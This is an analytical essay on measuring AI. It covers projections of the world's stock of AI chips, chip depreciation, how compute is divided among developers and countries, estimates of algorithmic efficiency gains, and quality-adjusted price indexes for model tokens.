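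Growth in spending can also stop much more abruptly than improvement in chips. Investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that five large cloud companies were on track to have more capital spending in the third quarter than cash from their operations.

A simple projection shows what a slowdown would do. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 13 million of them were sold that year. With 2.5 times as many sold in 2026, the total would be about 53 million at the end of the year. The last two rows of the table assume that 8-bit performance per dollar continues to improve by 30% a year:

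| After 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Additions grow 3.3-fold a year | 163 million | 526 million |
| Additions grow 2.5-fold a year | 137 million | 345 million |
| Spending stays flat | 97 million | 153 million |
| Spending halves in 2027, then stays flat | 75 million | 103 million |

If spending stayed flat, the stock of computing power would still almost triple in two years, because each year's purchases add to the existing stock. Extrapolating the trend of 3.3-fold annual growth would then overestimate the stock at the end of 2028 more than threefold. Even 2.5-fold annual growth requires spending to rise 92% a year. If data-centre investment rose at the same rate, it would reach about $3.7 trillion in 2028.

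The projection treats money as the only limit. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that chip production became a binding constraint in 2026 and that new factories take years to build (CNAS, 2026). When factories are full, more spending can raise prices instead of output. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* avoids this problem by splitting growth into better chips (1.35-fold a year) and higher production (1.65-fold). The split by spending still suits a forecast in which finance is the limit.

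### From chips sold to chips in use

Chips take time to get from the factory into a working data centre. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by late that year. But the full delay from sale to use may be longer, because Nvidia may book a sale when it delivers to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company receives anything.

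A constant delay between sale and use lowers the total without changing its growth rate, but a changing delay affects both. In early 2025, for instance, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months, so usable compute grew more slowly than sales for a while.

The delay before chips start work also varies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once. If the stock tripled to 20 million over a year, about 11 million chips would be running at the end of it. An analyst who applied the typical one-year delay to every chip would estimate 6.7 million.

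The wait can be longer if a company has the chips but not the grid connection to run them. The chips in the January total would draw more than 10 gigawatts at their rated power, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone because it has other equipment to run.

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference for now. All the chips it records for 2022 and 2023 amount to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025. The omission would matter more if sales growth slowed. If annual sales of computing power grow g-fold a year, the share of all computing power ever sold that is more than n years old is 1/gⁿ. Chips older than four years make up less than 3% of the total at 2.5-fold growth, but 35% at 1.3-fold growth, which flat spending would eventually bring. Failures are harder to ignore because they can affect new chips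 too, and the sales figures do not subtract them either.

Chips in working order can also sit idle. Epoch AI counts a chip as used when it is available to a developer and doesn't model how busy it is. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which should keep idle time low. Even a busy chip runs below its peak speed. At 40% utilisation, 16 million H100-equivalents do as much arithmetic as 6.4 million would at full speed.

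### Market value and capital services

National accounts distinguish the market value of a capital stock from the services it yields. Market value is what the machines would sell for today, which depends on all the future income buyers expect from them. *Capital services* are the work the machines do in a year. A four-year-old taxi may be worth a third of its original price but still carry as many passengers a day as a new one.

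Statisticians value a year's services at the rent that would just cover the owner's costs, known as the *user cost*. In its simplest form:

> user cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate)

Depreciation here means the share of its price that the asset loses over the year. At an interest rate of 8%, a $26,000 H100 has a first-year user cost of $10,700 if it loses its value evenly over three years and $6,400 if it does so over six, even though the chip does the same work in both cases.

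Epoch AI also gives a range of three to six years for the life of an Nvidia chip, though it calls the exact figures controversial. Some argue for a short life because much better chips arrive every year or two, so buyers will soon pay little for old ones, while others argue for a long life because old chips keep working and earning rent. These arguments are partly about different things, since a chip's resale value can collapse while the computing it provides hardly changes.

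Recent rental prices are evidence that AI chips have a long service life. Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020, and in November 2026 it still rented for $1.49 an hour on Akash. An A100 and its share of the server draw a little under one kilowatt, so their electricity costs about 9 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling and staff add to that cost, but an owner would still need a strong reason to switch the chip off.

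A shortage of power could lead operators to scrap machines that still earn a profit. Per watt of server power, a GB300 has about 3.3 times the 8-bit speed of an A100 and 1.7 times that of an H100, so an operator who can't get a larger grid connection can add computing power by replacing old chips, if new ones are available. In 2026 chips were scarce too, which was a reason to keep old ones. That scarcity also raised rents, so the high rents are weak evidence of what a six-year-old chip will earn once supply catches up.

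Chip life would matter much more if investment stalled. In the flat-spending projection, the total at the end of 2028 is 153 million H100-equivalents. A three-year chip life would remove the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 from that total, while a six-year life would remove almost nothing.

Capital services also offer another way to add up different chips, by weighting each by its rent. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025 with hourly rents of $1.30 for an H100, $1.60 for an H200, $3.30 for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. An H200 counts as 1.2 H100s by rent but 1 by 8-bit speed, and a GB300 counts as 3.0 by rent but 2.5 by speed. An index weighted by rent would therefore have grown faster than one weighted by speed as buyers moved to the GB300, probably because customers also pay for its larger memory. Capital services are the right concept for estimating how much computing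 the world can do, while market value is more useful for judging whether owners can recover their investment, and so whether they will keep buying.

### How much one developer has

No developer can use more than a small part of the world total. Epoch AI estimates the computing power available to five leading developers, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Growth |
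|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 3.1-fold |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million running with a one-quarter delay. Their combined compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025 while the world total tripled, so applying the world's growth rate to them would have produced too low a forecast.

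The estimate for OpenAI is one of the more reliable ones. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts this to the 1.74 million in the table using the power draw of the Nvidia chips sold over the period. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That figure is at least consistent with what is known about Anthropic's largest sites.

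Who owns computing power is a poor guide to who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned around a quarter, but about half of its capacity served its cloud business, and DeepMind's share was probably between a third and two-thirds. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all the computing power they use. Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX, which owns a competing developer.

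Developers then divide their compute between research and customers. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, went to research and development, and the rest went mostly to inference. More than half of Anthropic's went to research and training. A single training run uses far less than either amount. Meta owned about 830,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, of which about 560,000 were running and 250,000 were available for advanced AI. Its largest cluster had 100,000 H100s, and the largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000, or 4% of the 830,000.

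Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the world total for some years, as they take a larger share of it. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They would reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in five. After that, their growth could hardly exceed the world's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But the price of renting compute rose by around 30% in early 2026, so growth in spending now overstates growth in computing power.

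### How compute is spread across countries

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. These shares are based on where the chips are located, and Chinese companies can use more than their country's share because they also rent chips abroad.

The gap between individual sites is wider. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts for computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Horinger therefore has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with roughly 1,140 for GB300s, and its capital cost is $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with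 about $50,000 at Amazon's largest site for Anthropic.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, while the United States has about seven times China's. The site comparison is more relevant to the largest model a company could train in one place, and the national comparison to how much AI a country can run in total. Both comparisons measure capacity by peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 8% of the 1.8 million it expects Colossus 2 to have a year earlier.

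## Adjusting compute for better algorithms

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same training compute, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Training compute alone rates them about equal. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

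The most direct way to find this multiplier is to retrain models. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. The multiplier was therefore about 1.7 a year. Retraining large language models would cost far more, so researchers mostly rely on published results.

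### From a regression to a multiplier

A simple version of the regression is:

> C = k ln F + g (Y − Y₀) + constant + error

C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute and Y is its release date. The coefficient k measures how much the score rises with compute, and g measures how much it rises each year at constant compute. A developer who only wants to match last year's score can cut ln F by g/k, so:

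> yearly multiplier = e^(g/k)

With k = 0.168 and g = 0.297, the multiplier is 5.9. Small errors in k change the multiplier a lot because k is in the denominator of the exponent.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a more detailed version. They measured performance by models' error in predicting text, which falls as models get more parameters and training data. They assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and data, both growing at a constant rate. From 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals a multiplier of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which later authors usually round to 3.

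Text-prediction error is a poor measure of reasoning or programming ability, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. This puts all the models on one scale, even those that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

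The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Members of a family share algorithms and data, so differences in score come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168, which gave a multiplier of about 6 a year. Each family had only four models, and the multipliers estimated from the separate families ranged from 1 to 50 when uncertainty was included.

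*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) measured how quickly the smallest training run that reached each score on a benchmark index shrank, using models from 2023 to 2025 and no regression on compute. The median across score levels was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted mean was 57-fold.

| Data and method | Yearly multiplier | Interval or range |
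|---|---|---|
| Text-prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Joint benchmark scale, k from all models, date ignored | 2.7–3.5 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Joint benchmark scale, k from Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
| Joint benchmark scale, direct comparison of similar models | 10 | 2–400 |
| Joint benchmark scale, compute and date in one regression | 20 | 7–40 |
| Smallest run for each score, median | 16 | 9–30,000 |
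| Smallest run for each score, weighted mean | 57 | 9–30,000 |

The last two ranges cover the score levels that received any weight in the mean.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates of the gain from better algorithms range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over two years, the lowest rate compounds to a 9-fold gain and the highest to a 3,600-fold gain.

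A large part of the spread comes from k. On the joint scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, while the compute of the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold. Taking 4.5-fold growth, compute accounts for k × ln 4.5 of the yearly improvement, and the regression credits the rest to algorithms:

| Source of k | k | Due to compute | Left for algorithms | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
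| All models together | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2.7 |
| Average of the Llama families | 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 only | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22 |

This rough calculation comes close to the published results for each value of k. Roughly halving k raises the multiplier eightfold. The value of k estimated from all models is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and fitting a line without the date counts the effects of both as effects of compute. Adding the date to the regression is of limited help, because compute has risen over time and few old models had training runs large enough to show the effect of compute alone.

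Developers also differ in the quality of their algorithms at any given date. The 2024 model assumed they did not, which its co-author Anson Ho of Epoch AI now calls clearly false. If companies with better algorithms also choose larger training runs, the regression can overestimate or underestimate the growth rate. Ho accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

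The highest figures measure how fast developers catch up with existing models. Once one company has reached a score, others know that it is possible, may learn how, and can train smaller models on the first model's answers. The compute needed to match last year's best model can therefore fall faster than the compute needed to surpass it. The catch-up rate helps estimate how soon less well-funded developers can reach a capability, and therefore how quickly a legal threshold goes out of date, but forecasts of the best models need the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier.

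Even as a catch-up rate, 57 looks too high, because one score level raises it sharply. That level has data covering less than seven months and a rate of about 30,000 a year. Leaving it out lowers the weighted mean from 57 to about 25, so the median of 16 is the safer summary. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which made their successors look unusually efficient. When the author removed both models, the mean fell only to 44.

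Measuring algorithmic progress over short periods can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that to a year would give an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

Ho's personal best guess, which includes training after pre-training, is a multiplier of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Forecasters can reasonably rule out a multiplier of 1 but have little basis for choosing between 3 and 10.

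### Gains that grow with scale

A single multiplier is accurate only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models and undoing individual improvements. Most saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes since the LSTM, an older type of network, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate effects would predict a 21.7-fold gain.

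They then compared the LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high prediction error and 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. If error falls as F^(−α) with the old algorithm and F^(−β) with the new one, the saving is not a constant:

> multiplier ∝ F^(β/α − 1)

With β/α = 1.2, for example, every tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by a further 58%, without anyone inventing anything.

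Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The move from the LSTM to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and amount of data, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. The first two changes depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total gain when measured in logarithms. Ho and colleagues had extrapolated their own trend to a 22,000-fold gain, but starting from 2014 rather than 2012.

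The choice of baseline can also change the measured rate. One example is a series of ever larger models that all use *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so against that baseline the yearly growth is zero.

The evidence for these exact figures is thin. Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. In the version of the abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* published for the machine-learning conference ICML, the total is 6,930 instead of 3,360. The evidence that scale dependence exists is stronger than the evidence for its size, because the gap between the two designs already widened within the range of the experiments.

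A public competition provides a check at small scale. Contestants try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100s. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates from the records that compute efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026 with the data held constant, or about 2.2-fold when gains from better data and better use of data are included. Some of the winning techniques probably work only for models of that size.

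### Tasks, data and later training

The multiplier also depends on how hard the test is. Early models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. But they might have needed an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

Better data can raise scores on one test more than on others. Andrej Karpathy used a newer dataset to match GPT-2 Small on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, with about a tenth of the original training tokens. Gundlach warns that the newer dataset may simply resemble HellaSwag more closely than the original did. Part of the gain also came from not repeating the same data many times. Ho and colleagues' method cannot separate better data from better algorithms, so their estimate of "algorithmic progress" includes both.

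*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes it harder to count the compute behind a model. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an early language model, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. A developer that has never trained a larger model can't use distillation to surpass its own best one. Still, distillation does not explain the whole multiplier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes known distilled models from its main estimate, and including them only lowers the result from about 6 to about 5. The exclusion is incomplete because developers often don't disclose distillation.

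Post-training is even harder to include, because companies publish little about how much compute it takes. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the training compute. But these models also use much more compute per answer, which a multiplier on training compute doesn't count.

### Adding inference compute

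One way to include this cost is to combine the logarithms of training and inference compute in a weighted sum:

> ln F* = w ln F(training) + (1 − w) ln F(inference per answer)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much training compute counts relative to inference compute. If w is two-thirds, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the index as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

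The logarithms have some support. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives from a model of reasoning steps that accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, as experiments have also found. A constant weight is harder to justify, because it implies that GPT-2 could match today's best models if it ran for long enough, and that extra thinking helps as much in recalling a fact as in proving a theorem. In that paper's theory, the best way to use inference depends on the task's difficulty and the model's capability. Training also makes each step of reasoning more useful, but the weighted sum adds the contributions of training and inference separately.

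Researchers could estimate w by running models of several sizes with several limits on the length of their reasoning, then regressing the scores on the logarithms of training and inference compute. Developers' spending can be a misleading guide to w, even though a developer who chose the cheapest mix under this formula would devote a share w of its total compute to training. Google reported that inference took 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, which would suggest w = 0.4. But in those years inference spending mostly reflected how many people used the systems, since developers had few ways to improve answers with longer computation.

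A weighted sum is therefore reasonable for comparing systems on one kind of task, with a weight estimated for that task. Using it as a general index of AI capability would require a weight that applies across tasks, which nobody has measured.

### An unexplained residual

The regression for effective compute closely resembles the hedonic regressions that statistical offices use for computers. The term g captures the change in capability that compute doesn't explain, just as the time dummy captures the price change that a chip's characteristics don't explain. The researcher counts this unexplained change in capability as better algorithms. Economists measure productivity in the same way, as the growth in output left after accounting for labour and capital.

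The residual includes the effects of anything the regression leaves out. Intel's processor prices fell by an estimated 45% a year when the regression included one performance score and 9% when it included nine variables. Regressions for AI models usually include only compute and date. Spending on data, the compute of teacher models and the length of reasoning have all risen over time, so g includes their effects, along with that of any training aimed at the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for the effect of such training by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with ones they don't. Models scored slightly better on the reported ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

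Effective compute also has two problems that hedonic indexes mostly avoid. First, the estimate of k from model families rests on twelve Llama models, while a statistical office can compare many chips on sale at the same time. Second, the calculation divides g by the uncertain k and then takes an exponential, whereas a statistical office uses its time dummy directly. This can turn a real but modest improvement in scores into a very large and very uncertain number of FLOP. Reporting the yearly gain in score at constant compute, about 0.3 units with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 0.5, would avoid this conversion and be enough for many forecasts.

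### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Developers need compute to find algorithmic improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute used in experiments reported in the papers behind 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Excluding those that took negligible compute, the compute used per improvement grew 2.5-fold a year. Yet about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training, or with only eight H100s. The original Transformer experiments used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% of its peak speed would complete in about 28 hours.

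Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His compute totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that showed which ideas still help in large models, so they can understate the compute that progress requires. The Transformer, for example, took little compute to invent, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of its benefit appeared only in much larger training runs. However, researchers short of compute would use it more carefully.

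This creates a second dependence on compute. If efficiency gains grow with the size of training runs, steady growth in compute will look like steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute, rather than time, may explain most of the measured trend. Ho objects that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than larger scale.

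AI systems that do research could make algorithmic progress less dependent on compute, or could make a shortage of compute limit it sooner. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which more capable AI finds better algorithms, which then make the next AI more capable. By their rough calibration, progress would accelerate without more researchers or compute if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has recently raised productivity by about 9%, and that this effect is growing. A shortage of compute for experiments, for training or for running the AI researchers could weaken the loop.

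Progress at a fixed small scale suggests how fast algorithms might keep improving if training runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The competition with fixed data gives a rate of 1.6-fold a year. Over three years, these rates would raise effective compute 16-fold and 4-fold, compared with 27-fold at the usual multiplier of 3 a year. Even these two rates may be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because the researchers who found the improvements had more compute for experiments every year.

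## Price indexes for what AI models produce

Companies that build products on a language model usually pay a posted price per million tokens the model reads or writes. They reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. A price index for tokens reflects the combined effect of better chips, better algorithms, higher utilisation and thinner profit margins, because each lets a developer charge less for the same answer. Such an index is difficult to build because it is hard to decide when two answers are the same.

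Suppose a developer sells a model for $10 per million tokens and a year later replaces it with a better one at the same price. The price of a token has not changed, but if a model as good as the new one would have cost $20 a year earlier, the price of that level of ability has halved. Researchers can't look up the $20, so they have to estimate it from a measure of ability and an assumption about what extra ability is worth. Three studies from 2026 do this in very different ways.

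### Posted prices and a scale of ability

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 text and code models from 86 providers, mostly from archived copies of pricing pages. Zhu then estimated one ability score per model from 4,605 results on 64 benchmarks. An S-shaped curve relates a model's ability to its result on each benchmark, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ten anchor benchmarks, which have results for both older and newer models, keep the scores comparable over time. Only 500 models had both a price and an ability score.

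The index comes from a hedonic regression with one characteristic:

> ln p = a + βθ + dₜ + error

Here θ is a model's ability in standard deviations, β is the rise in log price for each additional standard deviation of ability, and dₜ is the price change up to month t at constant ability. Zhu ran the regression on overlapping 13-month periods and linked the results, so β could change over time. It fell from 0.80 to 0.44, meaning sellers were charging a smaller premium for ability by the end.

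From January 2025 to July 2026, a matched-model index of the same market fell by 0.07 a year in logarithms, or 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51, or 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89 (10% to 59%). The regression also allows an exact split of the result:

> change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average ability

The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average ability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, an improvement worth 0.58 a year in the regression. Adjusted for ability, the price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year. The whole decline comes from better models arriving at similar prices. The same pattern made matched-model indexes miss most of the improvement in Intel's processors.

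A few model launches account for most of the fall in the index. February and September 2025 contributed half of it. In the three months with the largest movements, models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.002. The rest of the movement in those months came from new models, including DeepSeek-R1 in February and the small versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in May and GPT-5 in September. Between January and July 2026 the index did not fall, and its movements add up to +0.05, with an interval of −0.19 to +0.28.

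The annual rate is therefore sensitive to the dates, which makes it a poor basis for extrapolation. Starting one month later lowers it from 0.51 to 0.43. Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, the figure in the first version of the paper. But for that month Zhu had switched from archived pages to live ones, which list different models, and the median price change among the 203 models that appeared in both months was zero. Zhu was right to drop August, but did so after seeing the result.

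Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Of three versions of this index, one rose by 0.31 a year, one rose by 0.79 and one fell by 0.48, and all three intervals include zero. Zhu measured the token counts once, in July or August 2026, and applied them to every earlier month, so the index misses any change over time in how many tokens a model uses. The data are consistent with a large fall in the price per task but don't establish one.

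### Suspect benchmarks and the spacing of the scale

A model's benchmark score will be too high if its training data included the questions, a problem called contamination. Zhu looked for it by testing whether models from different release years do unusually well or badly on a benchmark given their overall ability. Six of the nine anchor benchmarks that allowed this test showed such differences. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would other changes in how developers train models. Comparing models from before and after a benchmark's publication is a sharper test, but Zhu could not run it for seven of the ten anchors because almost every model in the sample is newer than those benchmarks.

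Zhu then removed the six suspect anchors and estimated everything again. The new ability scores ranked the models almost exactly as before, with a rank correlation of 0.998, yet the price index fell much more slowly. The size of the effect depends on how the regression handles errors in the ability scores:

| Treatment of errors in ability scores | All ten anchors | Six removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible range (main estimate) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
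| Scores pulled towards the average of models new in the same month | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Scores taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The estimated rate of price decline can change even when the ranking of models does not. Suppose two models sell for $1 and $4, a gap of 1.39 in natural logarithms, and next year's models are one unit more able at the same prices. If the ability scale places the two models 1.39 units apart, β is 1 and the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 63%. If another scale ranks every model in the same order but places these two 2.78 units apart, β is 0.5 and the price has fallen by 39%. In Zhu's data, removing the anchors left the gain in average ability at about 1.5 standard deviations but lowered the typical β from 1.00 to 0.48 when scores were taken as exact.

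None of the six rates is clearly the right one. The random draws ignore prices, which weakens the measured link between price and ability to about 61% of its strength. The rate of 0.51 is therefore probably too low if all ten anchors are sound. But the higher rates depend most on the anchors that failed the test, and without those anchors, only the rate of 0.38 has an interval that excludes zero. The range from 0.34 to 0.89, or a fall of 29% to 59% a year, describes the evidence better than the main estimate. In every version, the central estimate is at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate.

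Even clean benchmarks would leave the spacing partly uncertain. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the S-shaped curve determines how much ability separates a score of 50% from one of 88%. Other curves can fit the same results and imply different gaps. The method also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. And benchmark designers choose questions that today's best models get partly right, so the tests change as the models do.

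### Dividing prices by the Epoch Capabilities Index

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, take a simpler route in a preliminary paper. They doubt that hedonic regression suits AI, where progress often comes in jumps instead of small improvements to a fixed list of characteristics. Instead they take the launch prices of 21 leading models from March 2023 to March 2026, average the input and output price of each, and divide by the model's ECI score:

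> adjusted index = 100 × (pₜ / ECIₜ) / (p₀ / ECI₀)

The base is GPT-4, which cost $45 per million tokens at launch. The trend omits two models and gives six expensive ones a quarter of the normal weight. Across the remaining 19 models, the token price falls by 24.5% a year, with a 95% interval from a fall of 46% to a rise of 6%. When the token price is divided by the ECI, it falls by 38.5% a year. Bontadini and colleagues treat the difference of 14 percentage points as the part of the price decline that conventional statistics miss.

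Division makes sense only if a score of zero means no ability at all, as zero kilograms means no weight, and the ECI has no such zero. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 by convention and places every other model relative to those two. Predicted benchmark results depend only on the difference between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty, so Epoch AI could subtract 100 from every ability and difficulty score without changing any prediction. But GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet would rise from 15% (150/130) to 67% (50/30). An earlier version of the index used a different scale, on which GPT-5 scored 2.7.

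The choice of zero changes the price index considerably. Bontadini and colleagues cite growth in the ECI of 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 points a year since. Scoring each launch from those rates, and keeping their trend in token prices, gives these results:

| Scale | Fall in adjusted price per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 points added to every score | 25% |
| Published ECI | 31% |
| 100 points subtracted from every score | 48% |

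All three scales describe the benchmark results equally well. The calculation therefore can't show how fast quality-adjusted prices fell.

The published 38.5% doesn't match the published ECI either. The index values in the paper's appendix imply that GPT-5 scores 1.30 times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of 1.15. If GPT-5 is set at 150, they also imply a score of about 86 for GPT-4, but the paper's growth rates would put it near 118. The appendix dates GPT-5 to January 2026, but Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives 7 August 2025 for GPT-5 mini and nano, which OpenAI launched with GPT-5.

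Even if the scale had a meaningful zero, division would assume that a model's value is proportional to its score. On the published scale, a rise from 140 to 150 is a 7% improvement. According to Epoch AI's curves, the same rise increases the expected result from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a coding benchmark. The value of these gains depends on what the buyer needs the model to do.

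In a regression of log price on the ECI, it doesn't matter where the scale's zero is set, because subtracting 100 from every score changes only the constant a. The unit doesn't matter either, because β adjusts to it. The spacing between models' scores would still matter, as it does in Zhu's index.

The sample also limits the paper's token price trend to what leading developers charge for their flagship products, which is narrower than what a given level of ability costs. It contains none of the small, cheap models that produced the steps in Zhu's index in May and September 2025. It also excludes DeepSeek-R1, on the grounds that its price reflected a new competitor's deliberate attempt to enter the market. But buyers could use the model at that price, and in Zhu's data it accounts for about a third of the fall in February 2025.

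### From electricity to quality-adjusted output

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, use a price index to estimate how fast AI output in the United States is growing. They work out how many hours each type of chip ran from projections of data centres' electricity use, the chip's power draw and its share of the total stock. They multiply these hours by a rental price to get spending, and by the chip's speed to get physical compute. They then assume that half of the compute goes to inference and half to training and research, and adjust each half for quality.

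| Step | Growth from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spending on compute, from $90 billion to $219 billion | 2.4-fold |
| Physical compute, from 3.4 to 10.7 million H100-equivalents | 3.1-fold |
| Inference output: growth in spending × 16 | 39-fold |
| Training output: growth in physical compute × 2.8 | 8.9-fold |
| Both combined | 24-fold |

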